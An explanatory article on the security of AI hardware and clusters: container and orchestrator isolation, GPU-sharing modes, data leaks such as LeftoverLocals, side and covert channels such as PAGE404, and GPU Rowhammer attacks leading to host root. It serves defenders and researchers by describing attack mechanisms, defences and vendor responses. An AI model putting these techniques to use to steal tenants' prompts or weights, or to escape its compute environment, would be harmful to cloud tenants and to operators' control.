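# Security of specialised AI hardware, containers and orchestration tools

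## How AI computing environments are built and where attackers can enter

Modern AI models run on accelerators, chips built for the parallel arithmetic that neural networks need. Most accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), which were originally designed for drawing images. A GPU depends on a host computer with an ordinary processor and operating system, and on layers of software that package programs for it, decide where each user's programs run, and move data in and out. In a data centre, thousands of these machines may work as one system for many users at once. The security of specialised AI hardware, containers and orchestration tools is the study of where an attacker can send input to such a system or observe it (its attack surface), and what keeps each user's work separate from everyone else's.

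The design of AI data centres comes largely from high-performance computing, the kind of supercomputing scientists use for simulations. On that basis, Guo and Tomlinson (2026), in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divide an AI data centre into access, management, computing and storage zones. They also find that there are still no established standards for securing AI data centres.

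### From the notebook to the cluster

Fine-tuning a language model means training an existing model further on new examples. A researcher doing this often starts in a notebook, a web page where code runs piece by piece on a remote machine. The researcher logs in through a portal or a command line, imports a library such as PyTorch, and downloads a pre-trained model and a dataset from outside sources. All of this loads with the researcher's own permissions, so the security of the development environment depends on the honesty of many people the researcher doesn't know. In December 2022, attackers used a malicious package named torchtriton to target PyTorch through its dependencies, the other packages it needs to run. Guo and Tomlinson report that incidents with malicious models on sharing platforms such as Hugging Face have increased significantly. An attacker who compromises the development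 environment gains the researcher's passwords and access keys, the code and data, and the ability to submit jobs in the researcher's name.

To run on the cluster, the code must be packaged with its libraries. *NIST Guidance on Application Container Security* (Chandramouli, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2017) describes the usual process. A developer packages the code and libraries into an image and sends it to a registry, a service that stores images for others to download. A running copy of the image is called a container. The image leaves out most of the operating system because the container uses the kernel (the operating system's core) of the machine it runs on. Nothing verifies the contents of a downloaded image unless someone has signed it and someone checks the signature. Some registries also trigger the deployment of new images automatically, so an attacker who replaces one image there can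 get code onto every machine that uses it without doing anything more.

The orchestrator tracks each machine's free resources, decides where the container runs, and may restart it elsewhere if a machine fails. Slurm is common on clusters in the supercomputing tradition, and AI data centres have increasingly adopted Kubernetes, which manages containers. Ray, a framework that spreads Python programs over many machines, fills a similar role. An orchestrator's security depends on verifying who submits each request. An attacker who can submit requests can run programs on the cluster without exploiting a software flaw, because orchestrators are designed to run the programs submitted to them.

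The parties that share a cluster are its tenants. The Kubernetes documentation page *Multi-tenancy* gives no single definition of a tenant, which may be a team inside one company or a paying customer who never sees the cluster. The difference matters because colleagues usually trust each other to some degree, while customers have no reason to. Kubernetes separates tenants first by access rules, and the other protections depend on these rules because a tenant who can modify another tenant's records in the orchestrator can switch those protections off.

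### The container and its host

On the chosen machine, a program called the container runtime unpacks the image and starts it. The runtime relies on Linux kernel features described in *Security Assurance Requirements for Linux Application Container Deployments* (Chandramouli, 2017). Namespaces give each container its own view of the file system, running processes and network. Control groups limit how much processor time and other resources a container can use. Chandramouli notes that some resources, such as devices, have no namespace. A GPU is a device, so extra software has to bring it and its driver files into the container, and that software runs with high privileges on the host.

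A virtual machine provides a stronger boundary than a container. It has its own kernel and runs on virtual hardware supplied by another program, the hypervisor, so an attacker who takes over that kernel must still get through the hypervisor. Containers on one host all use the same kernel, so a single exploitable flaw in the kernel or the container runtime can let a program escape its container. Container escape is a form of privilege escalation, which means gaining rights that nobody granted, up to full control of the machine (root). On a GPU server, an attacker who escapes could reach the models and data of every other tenant on that host.

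Giving each tenant separate machines in a cluster only partly isolates them. Kubernetes warns that a skilled attacker could still use the permissions of the kubelet, the agent that runs on every machine in the cluster, to move to other machines. Google Cloud tells its customers that Kubernetes "cannot guarantee perfectly secure isolation between tenants". Operators who run untrusted code can put each group of containers inside its own virtual machine, though this somewhat reduces speed and compatibility. Virtual machines provide stronger isolation but can still be breached, and Guo and Tomlinson list hypervisor flaws among the threats to AI data centres.

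### The driver and GPU memory

Inside the container, the training code calls a library, which starts a program called a GPU kernel to perform a calculation on the GPU. GPU kernels are unrelated to the operating system's kernel. Programmers write GPU kernels for NVIDIA hardware using CUDA, the company's platform. AMD's equivalent is ROCm.

*GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan et al., 2026) describes who controls what on an NVIDIA GPU. User code has the lowest privileges. The driver, which runs in the host's privileged mode, allocates GPU memory, switches between users and sets the boundaries between them. On the card itself, a small management processor runs trusted firmware, and a memory management unit translates addresses and enforces the limits set by the driver. The driver must accept requests from any program that may use the GPU, so unprivileged users constantly send input to privileged code. A flaw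 in the driver is more useful to an attacker than most because it can give access to the memory of everyone on the GPU and, since the driver runs in the host's kernel, perhaps to the whole machine. The card can also read and write host memory without involving the host's processor, and a hardware unit called the IOMMU limits which parts of that memory it may reach.

GPU memory holds much of what an attacker wants: the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), training data as it passes through and, once the model is in service, users' prompts in processed form. Data-centre cards generally use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips in the same package as the processor. Workstation cards use GDDR, a graphics memory on separate chips around the processor. NVIDIA's RTX A6000, a workstation card with GDDR6, is also widely available in cloud servers. It supports error-correcting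 code (ECC), which stores extra bits alongside the data to detect and correct errors, but on GDDR cards ECC can reduce speed by up to 10% and takes up 6% of the memory. Lin and colleagues found two cloud providers offering A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC off by default.

Each process on the GPU has its own virtual address space, and a page table maps each block of addresses, or page, to its physical location. On NVIDIA GPUs, the table is a tree of four or five levels, and the driver chooses a page size of 2 MB, 64 KB or 4 KB. An entry at the lowest level holds a 46-bit page-frame number, which identifies a physical block. Locating a byte within a 4 KB block takes another 12 bits, so physical addresses can be up to 58 bits long. The entry also has flags that show whether the page is read-only, whether it is privileged, and whether it is in GPU or host memory.

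Isolation between GPU users therefore depends on the contents of a table. Suppose an entry maps one tenant's page to frame 5,000. If that number changes to 9,000, the tenant's next read returns whatever is in frame 9,000, no matter whose data it is, because the translation hardware uses only the table to find the frame. NVIDIA GPUs keep these tables in GPU memory, on the same kind of chips that store the tenants' data. The driver gives tenants no way to write to the tables, but this protects them only as long as the bits in memory stay as the driver wrote them.

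### Three ways to share a GPU

One job often needs less than a whole GPU, and idle accelerators are expensive, so operators divide them.

The simplest way to share a GPU is time-slicing, in which processes take turns on the whole card. For example, Kubernetes can advertise one GPU as four and assign a "replica" to each of four users. NVIDIA's *Time-Slicing GPUs in Kubernetes* warns that there is no memory or fault isolation between replicas. Each process still has its own page table, so the warning probably means that all replicas share the same physical memory, with none reserved for any of them. One user can fill the memory or crash the others' work, and only software settings keep their data apart.

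Multi-Process Service (MPS) runs GPU kernels from several processes at once, which makes fuller use of the chip. NVIDIA built it for programs that cooperate. According to NVIDIA's *When to Use MPS*, each process has a fully isolated address space, but a fatal memory fault or similar error in one process affects every process that shares the GPU, and all of them must exit before the service accepts new work. An MPS server normally accepts processes from a single user account. Administrators can remove this restriction with a multi-user setting, which NVIDIA describes as "dropping isolation between users".

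Unlike time-slicing and MPS, Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) separates users in hardware. NVIDIA (2025) explains that MIG splits a card into up to seven instances, each with its own path through the memory system, including on-chip connections, cache banks and memory controllers. On a 40 GB A100, a data-centre card, the smallest instance gets one of eight 5 GB memory slices and one of seven processor slices. Microsoft recommends MIG for production work on its Azure Kubernetes Service and suggests time-slicing for experiments.

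Many GPUs lack MIG, but it is no longer limited to data-centre cards. NVIDIA's RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell workstation card supports up to four instances. An operator can also time-slice a MIG instance, in which case the users sharing it have no hardware boundary between them. A customer whose provider uses MIG should therefore still ask who else is on the same instance. Even when containers on one host each have their own instance, they all send requests to the same driver.

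### Storage, networks and the way back

During training, the job writes checkpoints (saved copies of the partly trained model) to shared storage. Guo and Tomlinson say that hardware in large AI data centres fails daily and sometimes hourly, and that one failed machine can halt a run of several weeks, so checkpoints are essential. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) points out that a checkpoint is also a portable copy of the model. Storage systems release files to anyone with valid credentials, so an attacker who has them can steal the model without access to a GPU, or alter the file and wait for the next job to load it. Loading deserialises the file, turning stored bytes back into program objects, and in some file formats that step can run code.

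Training across many GPUs also requires constant traffic between machines. The fast networks that carry it use remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which one machine reads or writes another's memory directly. Below the operating system, each server has a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that administrators use to restart the machine and update its firmware remotely. Malicious firmware at this level has high privileges and survives reinstalling the operating system. When the job ends, the finished model goes to the researcher or to servers that answer users' requests, and the orchestrator assigns the GPU to somebody else.

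### Assumptions that AI clusters strain

Several assumptions behind ordinary IT security are unreliable in AI computing environments. The operating system does not control access to every resource, because the driver and the card's own hardware do much of that work on a GPU, and RDMA transfers largely bypass the operating system. Guo and Tomlinson warn that GPU memory may still hold remnants of the last tenant's data when a new user gets it. Some model files carry code, so they cannot all be treated as inert data. Ordinary defences guard the perimeter and trust the internal network, and Kubernetes does the same by default, letting every pod (a unit of one or more containers) talk to every other without encryption. The Foundation for American Innovation doubts that ordinary monitoring is practical in a training cluster, because most traffic never leaves the cluster, accelerator networks have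 no points at which to inspect it, and the usual techniques may be infeasible at such volumes. Its analysis covers sites with a single owner and a single tenant, so it leaves out the added difficulty of telling tenants apart.

### Where an attacker starts

How serious a weakness is depends a good deal on the access an attacker needs to exploit it. A remote outsider has only a network connection, so they need a reachable service such as a notebook server, an orchestrator's control page or a program that serves a model. A co-tenant is a legitimate user whose jobs run on the same GPU, host or cluster as the victim's. On a public cloud, anyone with a payment card may be able to become a co-tenant, and a co-tenant can run GPU kernels of their own design for as long as they keep paying.

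Some attackers never log in but send a malicious job or file, such as a doctored package, image or model, which the victim runs with the victim's own access rights. The machine's operator, or anyone else with physical access, is in the strongest position to attack because they control the host's software and can attach equipment to the hardware. To guard against such attacks, chipmakers offer trusted execution environments, which are hardware-protected areas meant to keep data secret even from the operator.

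Guo and Tomlinson describe the resulting distrust as a three-way dilemma in which tenants worry about their data, model owners about their weights, and operators about what the tenants' code might do. They also count autonomous AI agents as insiders, alongside employees and contractors. Attackers can also move between positions. An outsider who finds an unprotected orchestrator can become a co-tenant by submitting a job. Code that escapes its container as root has the operator's control over the software but not the hardware.

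### CVE numbers and CVSS scores

Published flaws in this stack usually carry a number from Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public list that dates from 1999 and that the MITRE corporation maintains under US government sponsorship. MITRE and authorised organisations around the world, many of them vendors, assign the numbers. NIST's *CVEs and the NVD Process* explains that a vendor can challenge an entry, which is then tagged DISPUTED. A CVE number is evidence that somebody reported a flaw and that it passed a vetting process, but not that the maker accepts the report or has fixed anything.

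The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates flaws from 0 to 10, and scores of 9.0 and above count as critical. NIST's *Vulnerability Metrics* states that the score measures severity and "is not a measure of risk". In its database, NIST rates only the innate characteristics of a flaw, and when a vendor gives no details it assumes the worst and assigns a 10.0. Each site therefore has to work out how much a flaw matters there. A container escape that scores 9.0 is an emergency for a cloud company that puts several customers on one host. A laboratory whose machines each serve one trusted team may have more time to fix it, unless the team runs images downloaded from untrusted sources.

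## Data left in shared GPUs: LeftoverLocals and later leaks

In January 2024 the security company Trail of Bits disclosed that a program on a shared GPU could read data that another user's program had just left there. Tyler Sorensen, a researcher at the company, found the flaw, called LeftoverLocals (CVE-2023-4969). Trail of Bits' *LeftoverLocals* (2024) demonstrates an attacker following a chatbot's answers to another user. The attacker, a co-tenant, needs only permission to run GPU kernels on the same card at the same time as the victim.

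### Local memory and why it kept old data

Most of a GPU's memory is global memory, which holds a model's weights. Local memory is much smaller and faster. It sits inside each compute unit, one of the blocks of parallel processors that make up the chip, and is usually between 16 KB and 64 KB per unit. AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XT has 84 compute units with 64 KB each, or about 5.5 MB in total. NVIDIA programmers call local memory "shared memory".

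A GPU kernel copies values it will use many times into local memory, because repeatedly fetching them from global memory would be slow. Matrix multiplication, which is most of the work in a neural network, relies heavily on local memory. When one kernel ends, the next one gets the same local memory, and the vulnerable GPUs didn't erase it in between. A correct program never reads local memory before writing to it, so erasing it would only slow down honest users. GPU makers had also spent years competing on speed in graphics, where leaks had rarely had serious consequences.

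An attacker's kernel reads local memory without writing to it first, which takes fewer than ten lines of code. To test for the flaw, Trail of Bits ran one program that kept filling local memory with a known number and another that looked for that number. On a server, the two programs could belong to different users or run in different containers. On the RX 7900 XT, the second program recovered about 5.5 MB per GPU kernel, all of the card's local memory.

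### How the listener recovered a chatbot's answers

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It chooses each token by passing numbers through a series of layers, each of which multiplies its input by a matrix of weights. In the demonstration, the victim used llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on one's own hardware, to run an openly available model with 7 billion weights and roughly 33 layers. The leaks added up to about 181 MB per query.

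The attack had two stages. First, the listener collected fragments of the weights, around 80 MB over a full pass through the model, and used them to identify which public model the victim was running, so the attacker could download a copy. Second, the listener needed only the input to the last layer, which is about 4 KB and fits whole in local memory. That layer's weights take up about 128 MB, far too much to steal through local memory, but the attacker already had them from the download. By multiplying the input by these weights, the attacker repeated the victim's final calculation and got the same token.

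Tokens in the copy were missing or repeated when the GPU scheduled the listener at the wrong moment, and sometimes a word was replaced by one of similar meaning, such as the name of a different technology company. A reader could still follow the conversation.

Sorensen and Khlaaf (2024), in *LeftoverLocals*, the paper version of the disclosure, state that the victim must be using a model the attacker can obtain. The researchers also demonstrated the attack only on a modified version of llama.cpp. They had replaced its routine for the last multiplication with one that kept the whole input in local memory. Their routine follows common GPU practice, and they say a more complicated method would work on the original.

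### Which GPUs leaked and how vendors responded

Trail of Bits tested 11 devices from seven vendors and gave the vendors 125 days to respond before publishing. It contacted them through CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws.

| Vendor | Finding | Response |
|---|---|---|
| AMD | Leaked | Optional protective mode, from May 2024 |
| Apple | Leaked | Fixes in A17 and M3 processors; an M2 MacBook Air still leaked in January 2024 |
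| Qualcomm | Leaked | Firmware 2.07, for some devices |
| Imagination | No leak in Trail of Bits' test, but Google found one on other models | Fix in driver kit 23.3, December 2023 |
| NVIDIA | No leak found | Stated that its devices were unaffected |
| Arm | Unexplained data, which Arm said was not a leak | Stated that its devices were unaffected |
| Intel | No leak found | No reply |

NVIDIA GPUs had leaked data in similar ways before. *CUDA Leaks* (2013) showed that a process could recover everything another process had left in an NVIDIA GPU's global memory if it requested exactly as much memory as the other had released. *Vulnerable GPU Memory Management* (2016) showed that original images could be reconstructed from data left behind by web browsers, photo editors and other ordinary programs. Trail of Bits suggests that these earlier findings may explain why it found no leak on NVIDIA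 cards in 2023.

AMD's fix needs the most attention from server administrators. According to AMD's *GPU Memory Leaks*, the new mode stops processes from running on the GPU in parallel and clears its registers (the small stores that hold values during a calculation) between processes. The mode is off by default, so a machine with the newest driver remains exposed until an administrator turns it on. AMD expects it to reduce performance, and the loss grows with the number of processes that would otherwise have run together. The MI300X, a data-centre accelerator, got a host driver update in May 2024, but the older MI210 did not get one until June 2025. In July 2025, AMD was still targeting October for some of its Windows drivers.

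### Why users could do little themselves

In principle, a programmer can close the leak by having every GPU kernel overwrite its local memory with zeros before it ends. But the compiler may remove this step because nothing in the program reads the zeros, so the programmer has to check the compiled program. This is difficult because, according to Trail of Bits, GPU binaries usually aren't stored as separate files and very few tools can analyse them.

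Most people who run AI models didn't write the GPU kernels, which are deep inside optimised mathematics libraries. Without reading that code, a user can't tell whether an application uses local memory. Attacks are also hard to detect, because GPUs neither check for reads of uninitialised local memory nor log them.

A driver that clears GPU memory can still leave data exposed. Mesa, a set of open-source graphics drivers, wiped local memory on AMD cards after each computation, but it launched a separate GPU kernel to do so. A listener already waiting in the queue could run between the victim's kernel and the wipe. The computation and the wipe have to happen as one uninterrupted step.

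The remaining option for users was to stop sharing GPUs. If each tenant has a whole GPU, nobody else can read leftover data while the victim's model is running, although the next tenant might still find data from the last kernel if nothing clears it at the handover. Trail of Bits thought it unlikely that large cloud providers were letting customers share vulnerable GPUs, but said it couldn't confirm this from outside. It did observe the leak on multi-user Linux servers, including between Docker containers.

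### Leftovers in other places

AMD's GPUs also kept old data in registers and global memory. The paper "Whispering Pixels" described how a malicious program could read leftover pixel data from GPU registers. In *Uninitialized GPU Register Access*, AMD offers the same optional mode as the remedy, and it was still adding to its list of fixed products in February 2026. In February 2025, AMD announced in *Cross-Process GPU Memory Disclosure* that its Linux drivers had failed to clear global memory properly. Linux 6.10 and later include a fix. AMD doesn't believe that flaw affected products using its ROCm platform, so graphics cards were more exposed than AI servers.

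Users' prompts can also stay in the host computer's memory. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026) tested a model that ran partly on an NVIDIA GPU and partly on the host's processor. The researchers planted sixteen marked prompts and recovered nine from host memory right after one request, and all sixteen after two more. They used a snapshot of the host's memory, which an ordinary co-tenant normally can't take, so this finding matters more for a stolen or compromised machine than for a shared one.

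### Inferring data instead of reading it

All of these leaks expose the data itself, and clearing the memory in time stops them. In a side-channel attack, the attacker instead measures their own program, usually how long an operation takes, and infers what a neighbour is doing from how the two compete for the same hardware. In a covert channel, a program with access to a secret deliberately slows the shared hardware in a pattern, which an accomplice in another tenant's space reads as bits. Clearing memory doesn't prevent either attack, because neither depends on data left in memory.

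The usual defence is to give each tenant separate hardware, as MIG does within one card, but researchers keep finding parts that MIG leaves shared. The survey *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024) describes one, the last-level cache of address translations, which let two MIG instances exchange data covertly. *Veiled Pathways* describes channels between instances that exploit, among other things, changes in the memory's operating frequency. In *Behind Bars*, Gu, Levine and colleagues (2026) found a side channel across the data caches that MIG does divide. This last finding has wider consequences because NVIDIA's documentation also presents MIG as a foundation for its encrypted GPU computing.

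### PAGE404: counting a neighbour's memory accesses

*PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) studied the GH200, an NVIDIA module that joins a 72-core processor to a data-centre GPU. The GPU can read the host's memory directly, which helps when a language model's working data outgrows the GPU's own memory. The GPU reaches host memory more slowly than its own, so the hardware counts how often the GPU uses each region of host memory. After 256 accesses, it alerts the driver, which moves the relevant 64 KB page into GPU memory. A program can tell that its page has moved because reading it suddenly becomes faster.

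The researchers found that the GPU has only 256 of these counters, in eight groups of 32. Each counter covers 2 MB of physical memory, and when a group is full, a newly used region takes over a counter from another region, whose count is lost. All MIG instances on the card share the same counters. A spy can therefore access one of its own pages until the count is just below the threshold for moving the page, wait, and then make the last few accesses. The page moves if the count survived, so if it stays where it is, somebody else's activity has taken over the counter.

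Two cooperating programs in separate MIG instances sent 8,500 bits per second this way with a 1.5% error rate, and 15,500 with an error rate of about 5% when they used two groups of counters. The researchers also used the method to identify which of ten small test programs a neighbour was running, with about 94% accuracy. They had changed those programs to keep their data in host memory, because the programs would not otherwise have used the counters.

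The driver also leaks information, because it handles requests to move pages in the same queue as other memory work, so a busy neighbour delays the spy's pages. From these delays, Nazaraliyev and colleagues could tell 20 language models apart with up to 94% accuracy. When they trained the classifier on a machine at one provider and tested it on a machine at another, accuracy fell to 72%, still far above the 5% expected from guessing. They also identified programs running only on the host's processor, with up to 89% accuracy. They attribute this to such programs holding a lock the driver needs, but the lock they describe belongs to a single process, so it isn't clear how the delay reaches another tenant.

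They also estimated the length of a prompt and its answer to within 4.6 tokens on average. This result seems some way from a realistic attack. The test used 20 prompts, answered one at a time by a single model with a billion weights, and the timing signal came from the victim's process starting up and shutting down. A commercial service keeps its model loaded and answers many users at once. The 20 models in the identification test also had at most about 3 billion weights each.

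The attacker in *PAGE404* needs an ordinary account and a MIG instance on the same GH200 as the victim, so MIG doesn't stop the attack. Giving each tenant a whole GH200 removes the shared counters, but the researchers argue that the driver could still leak between GH200s in one system. They don't report testing this. They propose dividing the counters among MIG instances and isolating each tenant's use of the driver. NVIDIA's virtual GPU software gives every tenant a separate driver but doesn't support machines with Arm processors, such as the GH200.

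NVIDIA told the researchers that it does not consider the findings a security issue, because the leaked information is coarse and untrusted tenants don't share NVLink, its fast connection between chips. The researchers reply that their attack doesn't require tenants to share NVLink. NVIDIA's point about coarseness is reasonable, since nobody recovered any prompt text. Its argument about NVLink is weaker, because MIG tenants on one card share the counters whatever connections they use.

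### A timing channel between separate GPUs

Even when every tenant has a whole GPU, GPUs in the same server still share the host. *NVBleed* (2025) showed leaks between GPUs connected by NVLink. In November 2026, *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, by Song, Cao and colleagues, described a leak between GPUs with no such connection.

Both GPUs reach the host's memory through a memory controller, the circuit that handles every read and write to the memory chips. The attacker's GPU repeatedly reads its own buffer in host memory and times the reads, which take slightly longer when the victim's GPU writes to host memory. The delay depends mostly on how many pages the victim writes to. At a constant 4 GB per second, writing repeatedly to a small area had almost no effect, but spreading the writes over a large area slowed the attacker's reads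 by about 80 nanoseconds.

The researchers trace this to the IOMMU, which looks up the address of each page. Its lookup tables are in host memory too, so a victim that uses more pages causes more lookups at the shared controller. On a workstation with two RTX 6000 Ada cards, the signal disappeared when they turned the IOMMU off and returned when they turned it back on. They couldn't repeat this test on their other two machines, which both have newer Blackwell cards. Turning the IOMMU off would be a poor defence because it would remove the limits on which host memory a GPU can reach.

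With a cooperating sender, the channel carried 20 bits per second with few or no errors. That is hundreds of times slower than *PAGE404* but fast enough to leak an encryption key in seconds. Without the victim's cooperation, the attacker estimates the length of the model's answer from how long each burst of activity lasts. In clean recordings with controlled answer lengths, the estimates ranked the answers by length almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.99. When answers ended naturally instead of at a set length, the correlation dropped to between 0.71 and 0.80. On the three larger models, the attack failed completely in three of nine attempts because the attacker could not tell where one answer ended and the next began.

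Song and colleagues also tried to detect whether a model had refused a request, since refusals are often short. On a very small model, the attack reached a balanced accuracy of 0.955, where guessing would score 0.5. On a model with 14 billion weights, it scored 0.65 and 0.82 in two runs and failed in a third. It didn't work on Mistral-7B, which rarely refused and answered most forbidden requests at full length.

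The attack also depends on how the victim runs its model. It worked on models that the researchers had set up to keep some of their weights in host memory, and that wrote to that memory steadily while answering. It also needed the host's memory to be busy, though the attacker can create that load. Against a standard production setup, the serving program vLLM with an add-on called LMCache, the attack did no better than chance in four different configurations. That setup wrote to host memory in short bursts, and the researchers saw no leak when average traffic was below about 2 GB per second. Requests less than about a second apart were also hard to distinguish. A busy commercial service is therefore a much harder target than a small deployment that uses host memory to save money on GPUs.

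The attacker needs an ordinary account and a GPU in the same server as the victim's, attached to the same memory controller. Giving each user a whole GPU doesn't stop the attack, and neither do containers or separate user accounts. The paper doesn't report a test across virtual machines. Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) would presumably not help, because it divides only the resources on the card.

Separate memory controllers stop or nearly stop the leak. On a server with two processors, each with its own memory, a victim on the attacker's side slowed the attacker's reads by 336 nanoseconds, while one on the other side slowed them by only 0.3. Operators can assign tenants who don't trust each other to different processors, but a typical two-processor server then has room for only two such groups. Victims can also hide their activity by constantly writing to a large area of host memory. With 256 MB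 of this padding, the attacker did no better than guessing, but the researchers haven't measured how much it would slow a real service. They wrote that they planned to notify hardware and cloud vendors, but not that they had done so.

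## Flipping bits in GPU memory: from GPUHammer to GPUThor

In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses certain places in memory so often that bits in nearby places flip from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. This lets an attacker change data they have no permission to write to, whereas the leaks in shared GPUs only let a co-tenant read or infer a neighbour's data. Researchers first described the effect publicly in 2014, in the ordinary memory of desktop and server computers. In 2025 a group at the University of Toronto used it to flip eight bits in the memory of a separate graphics card. By November 2026 the same group had used it to take full control of the host computer, even with NVIDIA's recommended defence switched on.

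### How reading memory can change it

Computers and GPUs use DRAM, a type of memory that stores each bit as electric charge in a tiny capacitor. The capacitors form rows, and the rows form banks. To read even one byte, the chip has to activate the whole row, which copies the row into a buffer that the bank's rows share. It has to close that row before it can read another in the same bank.

Each activation slightly disturbs the charge in neighbouring rows. Charge also leaks on its own, so the memory refreshes every row many times a second, about every 23 milliseconds on NVIDIA's RTX A6000 workstation card. A single activation does no harm, but if a program activates one row (the aggressor) thousands of times between two refreshes, a weak cell in a nearby row (the victim) can leak enough charge to flip its bit.

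The number of activations needed to flip a bit has fallen as manufacturers have packed cells more tightly, from about 139,000 in the older DDR3 memory to about 10,000 in DDR4. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) measured a minimum of about 12,300 on an A6000.

Reaching that number before the next refresh is harder on a GPU than on an ordinary processor, because a GPU takes about 300 nanoseconds to answer a memory request, roughly five times as long. A program that makes one request at a time gets only about 100,000 activations in 32 milliseconds, and it has to divide them among many rows, for reasons explained below. GPUs make up for slow memory by handling many requests at once. By using many threads in parallel, the researchers reached about 620,000 activations in 32 milliseconds, close to the memory's limit of about 700,000.

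The attacker also needs to know which addresses share a bank. NVIDIA doesn't publish this, but the attacker can work it out by timing reads, because reading two rows in the same bank takes longer than reading two rows in different banks.

### Target Row Refresh and decoys

Memory makers responded to the early attacks with Target Row Refresh (TRR), a defence inside the memory chip. TRR keeps a short list of frequently activated rows and gives their neighbours an extra refresh before their charge gets too low. It does this alongside the ordinary refresh commands, which arrive every 1.4 microseconds on the A6000.

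TRR can be defeated because its list holds a limited number of rows, apparently 16 per bank on the A6000. When the researchers activated 16 rows or fewer, no bits flipped, because TRR caught every aggressor, but with 17 or more, flips appeared consistently. Most of the rows in such a pattern are decoys that fill the list to keep the real aggressor off it. The pattern must also stay synchronised with the refresh commands. Otherwise, the list holds different rows each time and eventually includes the aggressor.

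Decoys use up activations that could otherwise go to the aggressor. GPUHammer's most effective pattern activated each of 24 rows once between refresh commands. A full refresh period has about 16,000 such intervals, so each row, aggressor or decoy, got about 16,000 activations. That is only slightly more than the minimum of 12,300, so only the weakest cells flipped. The researchers tested four banks for about 30 hours each and found eight flips in total.

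### GPUHammer: one bit in a model's weights

Eight flips were enough to ruin a neural network, because the bits in a weight are far from equally important. Many models store each weight as a 16-bit number with one bit for the sign, five for an exponent *E* and ten for a fraction *f*. The size of the weight is

(1 + *f*/1024) × 2^(*E* − 15)

A weight of 0.5 is 2^−1, so its stored exponent is 14, or 01110 in binary. The first of those five bits is worth 16. If it flips from 0 to 1, the stored exponent becomes 11110, or 30, and the weight becomes 2^15, which is 32,768. The weight is now 65,536 times too large, and the numbers it produces dominate the rest of the calculation.

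Lin, Qu and Saileshwar tested this on five well-known image-recognition models. One of them, ResNet50, labelled 80% of its test images correctly before the flip and as few as 0.02% afterwards, and the other four also fell below 1%. Two of the four flips they tried caused these large drops by hitting the top bit of the exponent. The other two hit the fraction and changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The attack failed on models with 32-bit weights because none of the flips hit the top bit of the exponent.

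These figures are the worst results from 50 attempts per model, with the flip landing on a different weight each time. Fifty attempts took about half an hour, and the attacker rarely needed that many. After eight attempts, the models had lost more than 99% of their accuracy on average.

In *GPUHammer*, the attacker shares a time-sliced card with the victim, and error-correcting code (ECC) is turned off. The attacker finds a weak bit in their own memory, then times the release of that memory so that the victim's model weights are stored there. This worked because the victim's software used a popular memory manager that immediately reuses released memory. Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) prevents this attack because different tenants' data never share a memory bank. The attack is also limited to sabotage, and an owner would soon notice a model that gets nearly everything wrong.

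### From one flipped bit to all of GPU memory

Three attacks published in 2026 target page tables instead of weights. NVIDIA GPUs store these tables in their own memory, where hammering can corrupt them too.

A bit flip in a page table entry changes the physical address the entry points to. The size of the change depends on which bit flips, and ranged from 16 MB to 32 GB among the usable flips that Lin and colleagues found for GPUBreach. The attacker can't choose where the weak bits are, but they stay in the same place, so the attacker can find one in advance and work out where a corrupted entry would point. The attacker then arranges for another of their own page tables to be there.

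After the flip, an address that used to lead to the attacker's data leads to one of the attacker's page tables. The attacker's program can now write to that table as if it were ordinary data, so it needs no further flips. It can enter any physical address on the card in the table, and then read or change whatever is stored there.

NVIDIA's driver initially keeps page tables away from users' data. GPUBreach found that this separation lasts only until the first 2 MB region of page tables is full, after which the driver takes the next region from the same pool as users' data. Filling the first region would normally take about 256 GB of data, far more than the A6000's 48 GB. GPUBreach cut the requirement to 1 GB by making the driver use smaller pages.

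They hammered six banks of an A6000 and found 34 flips, nine of them in a useful position. That works out at about three hours of searching per usable flip. Once they had one, taking over GPU memory took 17 seconds on average. They then used their access in three ways:

- They stole secret keys from NVIDIA's library for post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to resist quantum computers. A key stayed in GPU memory for only about 0.6 milliseconds, and the attack captured it in 44 of 1,000 attempts.
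- They changed a single instruction in cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library for matrix calculations. The accuracy of five image models fell from between 57% and 80% to about 0.1%. Checking the weights for tampering would not reveal this, because the weights were intact.
- They copied the weights of a language model from a running server.

In *GDDRHammer*, Hu, Brown and colleagues flipped bits on 16 of the 17 A6000s they tested, showing that the problem was not confined to one card. The most vulnerable card had about 17 times as many flips per gigabyte as the least vulnerable. They also worked out how to hammer a victim row from both sides, which lowered the number of activations needed from about 13,000 to 8,500.

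In *GeForge*, Wan, Guo and colleagues corrupted the page directory, the level above the page table. A corrupted directory entry can point to a fake page table that the attacker has written inside their own data. The team also found more than 1,100 bit flips on an RTX 3060, a common desktop card.

### From the GPU to the host

An attacker who controls the GPU can go on to control the whole computer. If they can write to the GPU's page table entries, they can change the flag that marks whether an address is in GPU memory or host memory, and then use the GPU to access host memory.

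The attacker's access to the host's memory depends on the IOMMU. If it is off, the attacker can reach all of that memory, including the operating system's record of which user owns each process. GDDRHammer and GeForge both require the IOMMU to be off. After finding a suitable bit, Hu and colleagues needed 63 seconds on average to flip it and gain access to any part of host memory. Many machines are exposed because the IOMMU is commonly off by default on Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux.

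GPUBreach works even with the IOMMU on. In *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips*, Schneier (2026) singles out this difference among the three attacks. GPUBreach can do this because the IOMMU can't block the GPU completely. The driver and the card's management processor exchange messages through buffers in host memory, and the GPU must be able to write to them.

The driver treats these messages as coming from trusted firmware and does not check them properly. An attacker who controls the GPU can change a message before the driver reads it. In the demonstration, the forged message's stated length exceeded the space the driver had set aside for it. The driver copied the message and overwrote its own data next to that space, including addresses it would later write to. This let the attacker change a value of their choice in the operating system's kernel and become root. Lin and colleagues found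 dozens of places where the driver uses data from the GPU without checking it.

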